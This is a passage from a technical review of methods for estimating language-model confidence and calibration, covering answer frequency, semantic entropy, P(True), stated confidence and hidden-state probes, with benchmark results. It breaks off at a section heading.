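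The repetition test compared how often a model gave its most frequent answer to a question with how often that answer was correct, using 100 responses per question from each of four OpenAI models at temperature 1. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model. In o1-preview, the best calibrated of the four, accuracy and frequency were roughly equal. The larger models were better calibrated than their "mini" versions.

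The test grouped replies by matching their text, so it would count "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" as different answers if a model used both. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates. Grouping by meaning could only raise the frequencies, so o1-preview may have been somewhat more overconfident than it appeared.

### Newer models

The models in that test now score far below newer ones. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly and o1-preview 42.7%. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found flaws in the benchmark, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, wrong reference answers and needlessly exact numerical answers. For *SimpleQA Verified*, they cut the set to 1,000 questions and accepted a range of values for many numerical answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the new set correctly and GPT-5 50.9%, and both attempted nearly every question.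 Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% but got 54.1% of those right, almost the same as GPT-5's 53.8% on the questions it attempted. Scores have since risen further, and a compilation of results on Hugging Face lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 77.3.

Other closed-book tests show similar progress. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions chosen because they were difficult for a group of open models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on these questions, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 professional and academic topics. Its main score runs from −100 to 100 and penalises wrong answers but not refusals. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8, so it gave only slightly more right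 answers than wrong ones. On a revised version in late 2026, Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly.

These scores count right answers, wrong answers and refusals, but they do not measure whether an answer that a model gives 90 times in 100 is right about 90% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran the closest recent counterpart to the SimpleQA repetition test in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers per question from Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, used another language model to group the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. On SimpleQA, TriviaQA (an older trivia set) and two sets of mathematics problems, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Models with half a billion parameters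 were about as well calibrated as models with 70 billion. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that calibration improved with size on lettered options, perhaps because small models have trouble with the multiple-choice format.

Post-trained models were mostly overconfident, so the agreement among their answers needs correction before it is used as a probability. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training models so that this agreement tracks correctness.

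Nakkiran and colleagues also propose a reason why base models should be calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers in all such cases would improve the model's predictions. Pre-training optimizes predictions, so it should make an adjustment this simple. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume that pre-training makes these adjustments, and have partial theoretical support for that assumption.

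Under this explanation, the model must adjust its first token to shift probability away from "Paris" in all its wordings, so it needs some estimate of what it will answer before it writes anything. This is plausible for a capital city, but much less so for a mathematics problem that takes several steps. The experiments fit this pattern, since base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once and underconfident when they reasoned first.

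None of this guarantees discrimination. Model A also needs no adjustment of this kind, because its confidence is 0.6 on every question and its accuracy is 60%, but its confidence is the same for correct and incorrect answers.

A model may have learned a fact even if its answers about it disagree. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimate that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have encoded 95–98% of the facts they tested, and that many errors come from failing to retrieve them. Whether a fact was never learned or just not retrieved hardly matters when deciding whether to trust the present answer. But it does matter when deciding what to do next, because letting a model think before it answers recovered a substantial share of the retrieval failures.

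### Semantic entropy

The share of the largest group ignores how the other answers are distributed. A model that names one city six times and another four times gets a confidence of 0.6, and so does one that names a city six times and four others once each, even though no other answer comes close in the second case. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, takes all the groups into account. Kadavath and colleagues had already estimated the entropy of a model's answers from 200 samples per question, and found it lower on average for trivia questions the model got right. But their version treated every wording as a separate answer. On programming problems it became less useful as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

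Farquhar and colleagues remove the variation in wording before they compute the entropy. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, ten in their main experiments, and record the probability of each.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go together as answers to "What is the capital of France?" A second language model judges entailment, and it need only compare a new answer with one member of each existing group.
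3. Add up the probabilities within each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

A simpler variant, discrete semantic entropy, skips the token probabilities and sets P(c | x) to the share of samples in group c. Take the question about the capital of Toledo District in Belize, and suppose that six of ten answers say Punta Gorda, three say Belmopan and one says Dangriga. Then

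SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The result would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 if all ten differed. Without the grouping in the second step, ten different wordings of "Punta Gorda" would wrongly give 2.30 as well.

Semantic entropy rises with uncertainty and can exceed 1. It can rank answers as it stands, but converting it into a probability of being correct requires graded examples. Farquhar and colleagues therefore judged it by AUROC, which measures ranking. They tested six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple arithmetic. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy without grouping, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

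An AUROC of 0.79 still means that in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one gets the higher confidence. The experiment also suited the method, since the models answered in full sentences, which can be worded in many ways. One-word answers vary less in wording, so grouping has less variation to remove and its advantage may well be smaller.

Grouping the answers can also go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The entailment judge put these in separate groups, so a correct answer received a high entropy. Whether a date and a year count as the same answer depends on what the person asking wants to know, which an entailment judge can't determine from the two answers alone.

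### Errors that repeat

None of these readouts can detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. If a model says "Chicago" in all hundred replies about where Barack Obama was born, the frequency is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had always given the correct answer, "Honolulu". Taking more samples doesn't reveal the error, and neither do the token probabilities, because they describe the same distribution that the samples come from.

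Farquhar and colleagues are open about this limit. They set out to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that another random draw could have produced something else. Their example is a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which sometimes gives the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Repetition exposes that kind of error. A misconception that the model absorbed from its training text is different, and the method was never meant to catch it. (Why such errors form is a separate question about well-known subjects.)

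Wrong answers that a model repeats consistently limit how well agreement between samples can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 600 questions right and 400 wrong. It gives the same answer in every sample for all 600 right answers and 100 of the wrong ones, but its answers vary on the other 300 questions. If each right answer is compared with each wrong one, the right answer has higher agreement in three quarters of the pairs and ties in the rest. AUROC is therefore 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875, and drawing more samples will not raise it. Even at the strictest cut-off, which keeps only answers with perfect agreement, one in seven of the answers kept is wrong.

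In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of a set of trivia questions from Llama-3-8B, a small model. On some of the questions it never got right, the model gave the same wrong answer almost every time, while on others its wrong answers were scattered. Li and colleagues take the first pattern to mean that the model firmly believes something false and the second to mean that it is unsure. They point out that a common training target for confidence, the share of sampled answers that are correct, is 0 in both cases.

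The share of errors that are stable is harder to estimate. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error, since semantic entropy outperformed methods that could in principle also detect other errors. This inference is weak because one of those methods was a classifier trained on just 400 questions per dataset, which may have done worse for lack of data. The overconfidence of post-trained models shows that stable errors also occur, because a model whose answers are correct less often than their frequency would suggest must be repeating some of its mistakes.

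Varying the question as well as the random draw is a partial remedy, which Farquhar and colleagues suggest as an extension. A model's top answer can change with the prompt, as it did for the Toledo District question, so rewording the question could expose some errors that look stable under a single prompt, though not those the model repeats under every wording.

### Cost and access

The readouts differ considerably in what they demand of the user.

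| Readout | Answers per question | Token probabilities | Further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 1 | Needed | None |
| Frequency of the answer | 50 to 100 in the studies above | Not needed | Grouping the answers |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | Needed | 18 to 90 entailment checks |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 10 | Not needed | 18 to 90 entailment checks |

The number of entailment checks depends on how much the answers disagree. If all ten mean the same thing, each answer after the first needs one comparison in both directions, for a total of 18 checks. If all ten differ, each must be compared in both directions with every group before it, for a total of 90. The readout therefore requires the most computation on the questions where the model is least sure. Even without such checks, the SimpleQA repetition test required 432,600 answers from each model.

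Companies that offer a model only through an online service decide whether to reveal its token probabilities. OpenAI did not reveal them for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, although it did later. They therefore used the discrete variant of semantic entropy, which can be computed by sampling answers to the same question repeatedly, without token probabilities. On the models where they could compare the two, the discrete variant performed about as well as the full version.

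Repeated sampling wastes money when the model's probabilities are available and the answer is a single token with no synonyms, such as an option's letter. The first reply already comes with the exact probability that a hundred samples would only estimate.

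## Confidence a model reports when asked

Repeated sampling infers confidence from how a model answers, but researchers can also ask the model about an answer it has already given. For P(True), they show the model its answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of the token that stands for "True". For stated confidence, they ask the model to write a percentage or choose a phrase such as "highly likely". Anyone who can use a chatbot can obtain stated confidence because, unlike P(True), it doesn't require token probabilities.

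### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to "(A)" when a prompt repeats the question, gives a proposed answer and offers the options (A) True and (B) False. Different wordings of the same answer don't split this confidence, since "Washington" and "George Washington" can each have a P(True) near 1.

The base models generated the answers themselves, at temperature 1, on trivia, arithmetic and other tasks. With only a short fixed prompt, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Calibration became reasonable when the prompt began with twenty examples from the same test, each with an answer and the correct verdict on it. The examples did much less to improve the separation of right answers from wrong ones. This may be because twenty verdicts show roughly how often answers on that test are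 right, which helps set the general level of confidence but not tell one answer from another.

Results improved again when the prompt also listed five sampled answers to the question. For a question about the third president of the United States, the prompt might list James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and Thomas Jefferson (twice), then end with the question of whether James Monroe is correct. The list helped on all the short-answer tasks, but less on long answers such as programs. Some of the gain probably comes from agreement among the samples, which answer frequency also uses.

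P(True) worked better in larger models. Kadavath and colleagues found that models were more accurate on the answers to which they gave a P(True) above 0.5 than on all their answers, and this gap widened as models grew from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. It widened even though larger models' answers are harder to judge. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

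P(True) is not clearly better than asking the model to state its confidence as a number. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two by Brier score on TriviaQA. P(True) did better for Olmo-3-7B (0.170 against 0.272) but worse for Qwen3-8B (0.325 against 0.246) and gpt-oss-20b (0.244 against 0.120).

### How stated confidence compares with accuracy

Wei and colleagues asked four models for a best guess and a confidence percentage on each question in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of hard factual questions. Accuracy rose with stated confidence but was well below it in every model. Both larger models were better calibrated than their "mini" versions. Even o1-preview overstated its confidence, although how often it gave an answer across repeated attempts roughly matched how often that answer was correct.

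The choice of questions explains part of the gap. A model calibrated on questions in general will look overconfident on questions chosen because an OpenAI model had answered them wrong. But this cannot explain the whole gap, since o1-preview's answer frequencies come from the same questions.

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) measured stated confidence on the same questions, then repeated the test with four answer options. The paper does not include the sums in this table.

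| Model | Open: accuracy | Open: ECE | Sum | Options: accuracy | Options: ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.801 | 0.734 | 0.037 | 0.771 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.204 | 0.612 | 0.816 | 0.654 | 0.165 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.085 | 0.750 | 0.835 | 0.474 | 0.320 | 0.794 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.056 | 0.799 | 0.855 | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.813 |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives the average confidence. This estimate is rough here because the models declined some questions and were not overconfident in quite every bin. It suggests that average stated confidence was around 0.8 for every model in both formats, while accuracy ranged from 6% to 73%. Chhikara concludes that larger models are better calibrated and that answer options improve calibration. Both statements hold for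 ECE, but mainly because accuracy rose closer to the average stated confidence, which barely changed.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models on reasoning tasks. The models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. This pattern would appear if the models' reported confidence varied less than their accuracy from task to task.

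Newer models can do much better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test, GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069, though a human tester did better than both. But newer models are not always better calibrated: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.188. On TriviaQA, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet, with ECEs below 0.05. These figures are based on only 99 questions per model. The DeepSeek model answered 90 correctly, so its AUROC depends on just nine errors.

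Stated confidence is less well calibrated on harder tests. On MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of the MMLU exam questions, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. In every model tested, stated confidence was also worse calibrated than the token probabilities. Recent models still report high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents, so it was not a closed-book test. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence between 90 and 100. The 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5, and 83% were correct.

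The usefulness of stated confidence also depends on which failures it detects. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separated confident errors from replies in which the model expressed uncertainty, for instance by writing "I don't know". They found that verbal signals of uncertainty were best suited to detecting the uncertain replies. A test that counts those replies as errors can make stated confidence look more useful than it is, because users can already see the doubt in them.

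### What the reported number measures

When a model states 85% confidence, the figure could be a readout of the token probabilities behind its answer, and so add no information to them. It could also come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations, and whether the model computes its confidence while answering or only when asked for it. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, on TriviaQA questions.

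The prompt shows the question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break, then instructions to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ends with a colon, after which the model writes its choice. The model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at the line break cannot reflect the request for a confidence. If that state already holds a confidence, the model must have computed it before it read the request.

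Kumaran and colleagues first steered the model by extracting a direction in the hidden states that separates high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones, then adding it at one position at a time. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the final colon also shifted the stated confidence, but in layers 30 to 35. Adding it at the control position, the token right after the line break, had no effect.

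Next they replaced the answer's tokens with averages to destroy the information about the answer, and stated confidence dropped to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original hidden state at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control token recovered none. Restoring the colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected so close to the output. In the reverse test, overwriting the line break or the colon with an average state partly disrupted the ratings.

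To rule out that the line break carries only the content of the answer, Kumaran and colleagues transplanted its hidden state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and a state from a high-confidence answer raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Transplants between answers of similar confidence caused only a small general disturbance.

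Finally, they traced how confidence reaches the rating by blocking attention between positions, using a shorter prompt in which the model gives its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9. When the colon could not attend to the question or the answer, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than in the control. When it could not attend to the line break, up to 21% changed. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The model thus gathers a confidence from the answer's tokens, stores it at the line break and retrieves it at the colon to produce the rating.

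Kumaran and colleagues investigated what is stored by trying to predict the stated confidence from six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and minimum. Together, the summaries explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Interfering with the position from which the model generates the first word of its answer did not change the stated confidence. Both results suggest that stated confidence comes from a separate evaluation rather than a readout of token probabilities.

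A separate evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so some of that extra 38% may be unrelated to correctness. The claim that the model computes confidence while answering also needs a small qualification, because the experiments ran on a second prompt that opened by announcing an answer the model had given earlier. This opening may itself lead the model to evaluate the answer.

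The line break played the same role when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, on mathematics and exam questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers, overwriting the line break had no effect, apparently because the reasoning text also held the same information. Even in Gemma, blocking a single route left most ratings intact, and Kumaran and colleagues regard the stored value as the main, but not the only, source of stated confidence.

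### Where the inflation arises

A model's reported confidence can be inflated when the answer appears to be its own. The base models in the P(True) experiments were not explicitly shown who had written an answer, but the chat format labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed identical answers to MMLU questions in either the user's or the assistant's turn and asked six open chat models how likely each answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.27 for phrases. The models rated all four options for each question, including ones they would not have chosen, so the label alone raised their confidence.

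Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that inflate stated confidence. They mainly studied two chat models with about 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families. They selected questions that a model got wrong and where replacing its answer with the correct one made its confidence fall sharply. They then traced which components accounted for the difference in confidence between the two versions of the prompt.

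The inflation came mostly from a small group of MLPs and attention heads in the middle and late layers. Within each model, this group was largely the same across three sets of questions. Under 0.6% of the connections between components reproduced more than 70% of the effect. Removing those connections eliminated 74–79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones.

Weakening the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of questions about both famous and obscure subjects, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020. However, ECE does not measure discrimination, the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A slightly weaker intervention left a higher ECE (0.063) but a lower Brier score (0.146 against 0.161), so the stronger intervention had lost some discrimination.

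Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit responds to whichever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. This seems to conflict with the evaluation of answer quality that Kumaran and colleagues describe. The two findings are compatible if the model stores a moderately informative evaluation after the answer and later layers then raise the reported confidence across answers in general. Separate studies have found the stored confidence and the inflating circuit in Qwen 2.5 7B, but neither tested whether the two work together in this way.

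### Small models that almost always state high confidence

If a model reported the same high confidence for every answer, its reports could not help decide when to answer. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven small chat models 524 TriviaQA questions and asked them to follow each answer with a percentage. On average, the models stated 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers. The stated percentages separated correct from incorrect answers only modestly, with AUROC between 0.527 and 0.683, and largely because of the few answers given lower percentages. Token probabilities were almost useless for predicting the stated percentages.

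The information was missing from the stated numbers but not from the network. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli compared several readouts of Gemma 3 4B on the same 1,000 TriviaQA questions:

| Readout | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.554 |
| Entropy of the first token's probabilities | 0.701 |
| Probes on hidden states, six positions | 0.619 to 0.837 |

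The model answered 57.2% of the questions correctly and gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers. Even if the other 2.3% were all wrong, discarding them would raise its accuracy only to 58.5%. The probes had an advantage over the stated percentage because they were trained on 2,000 other questions with graded answers. But the entropy, which also needed no training, still performed far better than the stated percentage.

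Cacioli stresses that these results depend on the prompt as well as the model. Qwen 2.5 7B was one of the seven models whose percentages clustered at the top. But when Kumaran and colleagues, also using TriviaQA, showed it the answer first and then asked it to choose among ten phrases, it had an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65. Cacioli tested ten similar phrases with the instructions before the question. Most of the models stopped answering properly, and their accuracy fell from 59–76% to below 5%.

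### When text is all a user has

Someone who can get a model's confidence only by asking for it should first check how the reported values are spread. If nearly all are the same, rescaling cannot help, and the only remedy is a different prompt or readout. The Qwen results suggest asking for the confidence in a separate step, after the answer. Worked examples are less dependable. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, they improved stated confidence consistently on mathematics problems but not on TriviaQA.

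A user can also paste the model's answer into a new message as the user's own suggestion, then ask how likely it is to be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this reduced ECE for all six models, but did not measure whether it improved the ranking. Lowering every confidence by the same amount could reduce ECE without changing the ranking.

If a model's stated confidence varies from answer to answer, it is more useful for ranking the answers than as a probability. A user who grades a sample of answers can correct the stated numbers by histogram binning, but the sample has to resemble the questions the user will ask later. A model that states about 80% confidence whether it is right 6% or 73% of the time needs a new correction whenever the difficulty of the questions changes.

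If a user can afford many replies per question, answer frequency is an alternative that also needs only text.

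## Confidence read from hidden states

Anyone with access to a model's weights can save the hidden states it computes as it reads a question or writes an answer. They can then use graded answers to train a probe that predicts from these states whether an answer is correct. This method doesn't rely on the model's text, so it doesn't require repeated sampling or a second question about confidence.

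### Building a probe

The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Collect several thousand questions with known answers.
2. Have the model answer them, and grade each answer as right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0).
3. For each question, save the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts y from h, using only some of the questions.
5. Test it on the rest.

Logistic regression turns a hidden state into a confidence c with the formula

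c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w · h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing the w and b that maximise the total log-probability of the grades:

Σ_i [ y_i ln c_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − c_i) ]

The language model's weights stay fixed. Because h contains thousands of numbers, a probe can memorise a small set of questions, so researchers usually add a penalty on large probe weights. They prefer a weighted sum to a larger network partly because a weighted sum can compute little by itself, so if it succeeds, the hidden state already contained the information in a fairly accessible form.

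Trying every layer and reporting the best score on the test questions overstates how well the probe works, so the layer should be chosen on separate questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) instead probes every fifth layer and averages the results. It also weights the grades so that right and wrong answers count equally in total. This hardly affects the reported AUROC, but it spoils calibration. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the weighting divides the probe's estimated odds of a correct answer by four, so a confidence that should be 0.8 comes out as 0.5.

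The choice of token matters more. A question probe reads the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. It therefore gives every answer to a question the same confidence, even if the model sometimes says that the capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan. An answer probe reads a state computed during or after the answer, so it can give the two towns different confidences, but only once the model has begun to answer. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) read the exact tokens that state the answer, such as "Punta Gorda" in a full sentence about Toledo District. Their probe detected errors better than existing methods.

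### P(IK), the probability that "I know"

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the ideal prediction was 0.67.

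Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with the P(IK) output, so P(IK) is not quite a probe. It shows what a model can learn to predict about itself, whereas a probe on fixed hidden states shows what those states already contained. P(IK) also predicts accuracy rather than knowledge in any deeper sense. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about three quarters of the time by picking numbers at random.

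On new trivia questions, P(IK) from the 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated. Without further training, Kadavath and colleagues then applied it to other tasks:

| Questions | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.200 |

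Calibration was worse on the new tasks mostly because P(IK) was too low. On story completion, P(IK) was low for nearly every question, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 obtained by predicting 0.5 every time.

The formula for logistic regression shows how a model can still rank questions well on a new task when its confidences are no longer calibrated. If w · h shifts by the same amount for every question, the order of the questions stays the same but every confidence changes. A shift of −3, for example, lowers a confidence of 0.80 to 0.17. Arithmetic seems to be such a case, since P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia. When Kadavath and colleagues added arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data, the Brier score on arithmetic fell from 0.194 to 0.042, while AUROC rose only from 0.928 to 0.987.

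P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, even though it was trained on questions without source material. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. A readout that detected only how obscure the topic was would not be expected to rise that much.

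### Features for known and unknown names

A probe finds whatever direction best predicts the grades, and its weights don't explain what that direction represents. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, worked the other way round and looked for signals that the model already used. They relied on sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions picked from a large dictionary:

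h ≈ Σ_j a_j d_j + constant

Each direction d_j is a feature, and a_j is its strength, which is zero for most features at any given token. Ferrando and colleagues asked the Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. Then they searched for features that were active at the end of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

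They found features for both known and unknown entities, and the best ones worked for all four types of entity. In the smaller, 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another for the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "20 Angry Men". The most general features were in the middle layers.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the hidden states of the chat version of the model (h + αd_j) while it answered questions about 100 unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, and adding the known-entity feature made refusals slightly rarer. With the known-entity feature added, the model also invented facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The added vectors were about twice as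 long as the hidden state itself, and at that size they may have effects that the features never have at their normal strength. To avoid this problem, a second test altered the weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, but these features also changed refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusal to a signal that pre-training had already produced. The features also affect recall. Adding the unknown-entity feature made later attention heads, including those that extract facts about an entity, attend less to the entity's name, even when the entity was famous.

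This feature measures whether the model recognizes a name, which is coarser than confidence in a fact. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the feature must have the same strength at the end of the name as it would if the prompt went on to ask for the year of founding.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict, once the question is complete, whether the model will answer it wrongly. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, the best feature separated questions the model answered correctly from those it got wrong with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", so it seems to represent missing information in general. They tested it on a mix of well-known and obscure films, cities and songs, and did not measure the AUROC among entities that the model recognises equally well.

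### Ranking the answers to one question

An answer probe allows a test in which familiarity can't help, because it can compare several answers to the same question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this into a definition of knowledge. Take all plausible answers to a question, of which n_c are correct and n_w wrong, and give each a score s. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that score, is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

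K = (1 / (n_c n_w)) · Σ_i Σ_j 1(s_i > s_j)

Here i runs over the correct answers and j over the wrong ones. K is the same as AUROC within a single question, except that ties count as zero. K depends on the scoring method, so the same model can have different values of K when its answers are scored by token probabilities, P(True) or a probe. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities.

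They tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1, had a language model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. The probe was a logistic regression trained on other questions, mostly ones where the model's greedy answer was correct. For each of those, they used the greedy answer as a correct example and a wrong answer sampled at high temperature as an incorrect one.

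For the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 9B produced the following scores. (BMW makes an engine called the B58.)

| Answer | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
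| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1. Its scores are much less useful as confidences, because the correct answers, "Volvo" and "BMW Group", get only 0.080 and 0.065. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject every answer in the table.

Across all three models and four kinds of question, the probe gave a higher K than any output score. The average relative gap was 40% (a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be 40%), with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best output score. The comparison somewhat favours the probe because it was trained on graded answers, while the output scores had no training. A trained combination of output scores might have closed part of the gap.

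In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. For some of those questions, the samples included another correct wording, or sampling only narrowly missed the reference answer. The share is 7.2% if it includes only questions where no sample was correct and the reference answer had a probability below 0.01. Luck could explain some cases, because a random ranking puts one correct answer above m wrong ones with probability 1/(m + 1), which is 20% when m is 4. These cases are harder to explain by a probe that merely favours answers the model finds likely, since the model found these answers extremely unlikely.

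The practical gain is smaller than the 40% suggests. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. At least one sample was correct for 44.3% of the questions, so the probe picked a correct answer only about half the time when one was available. Adding the reference answer to the candidates would have raised the probe's result to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer.

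### Right answers that never reach the output

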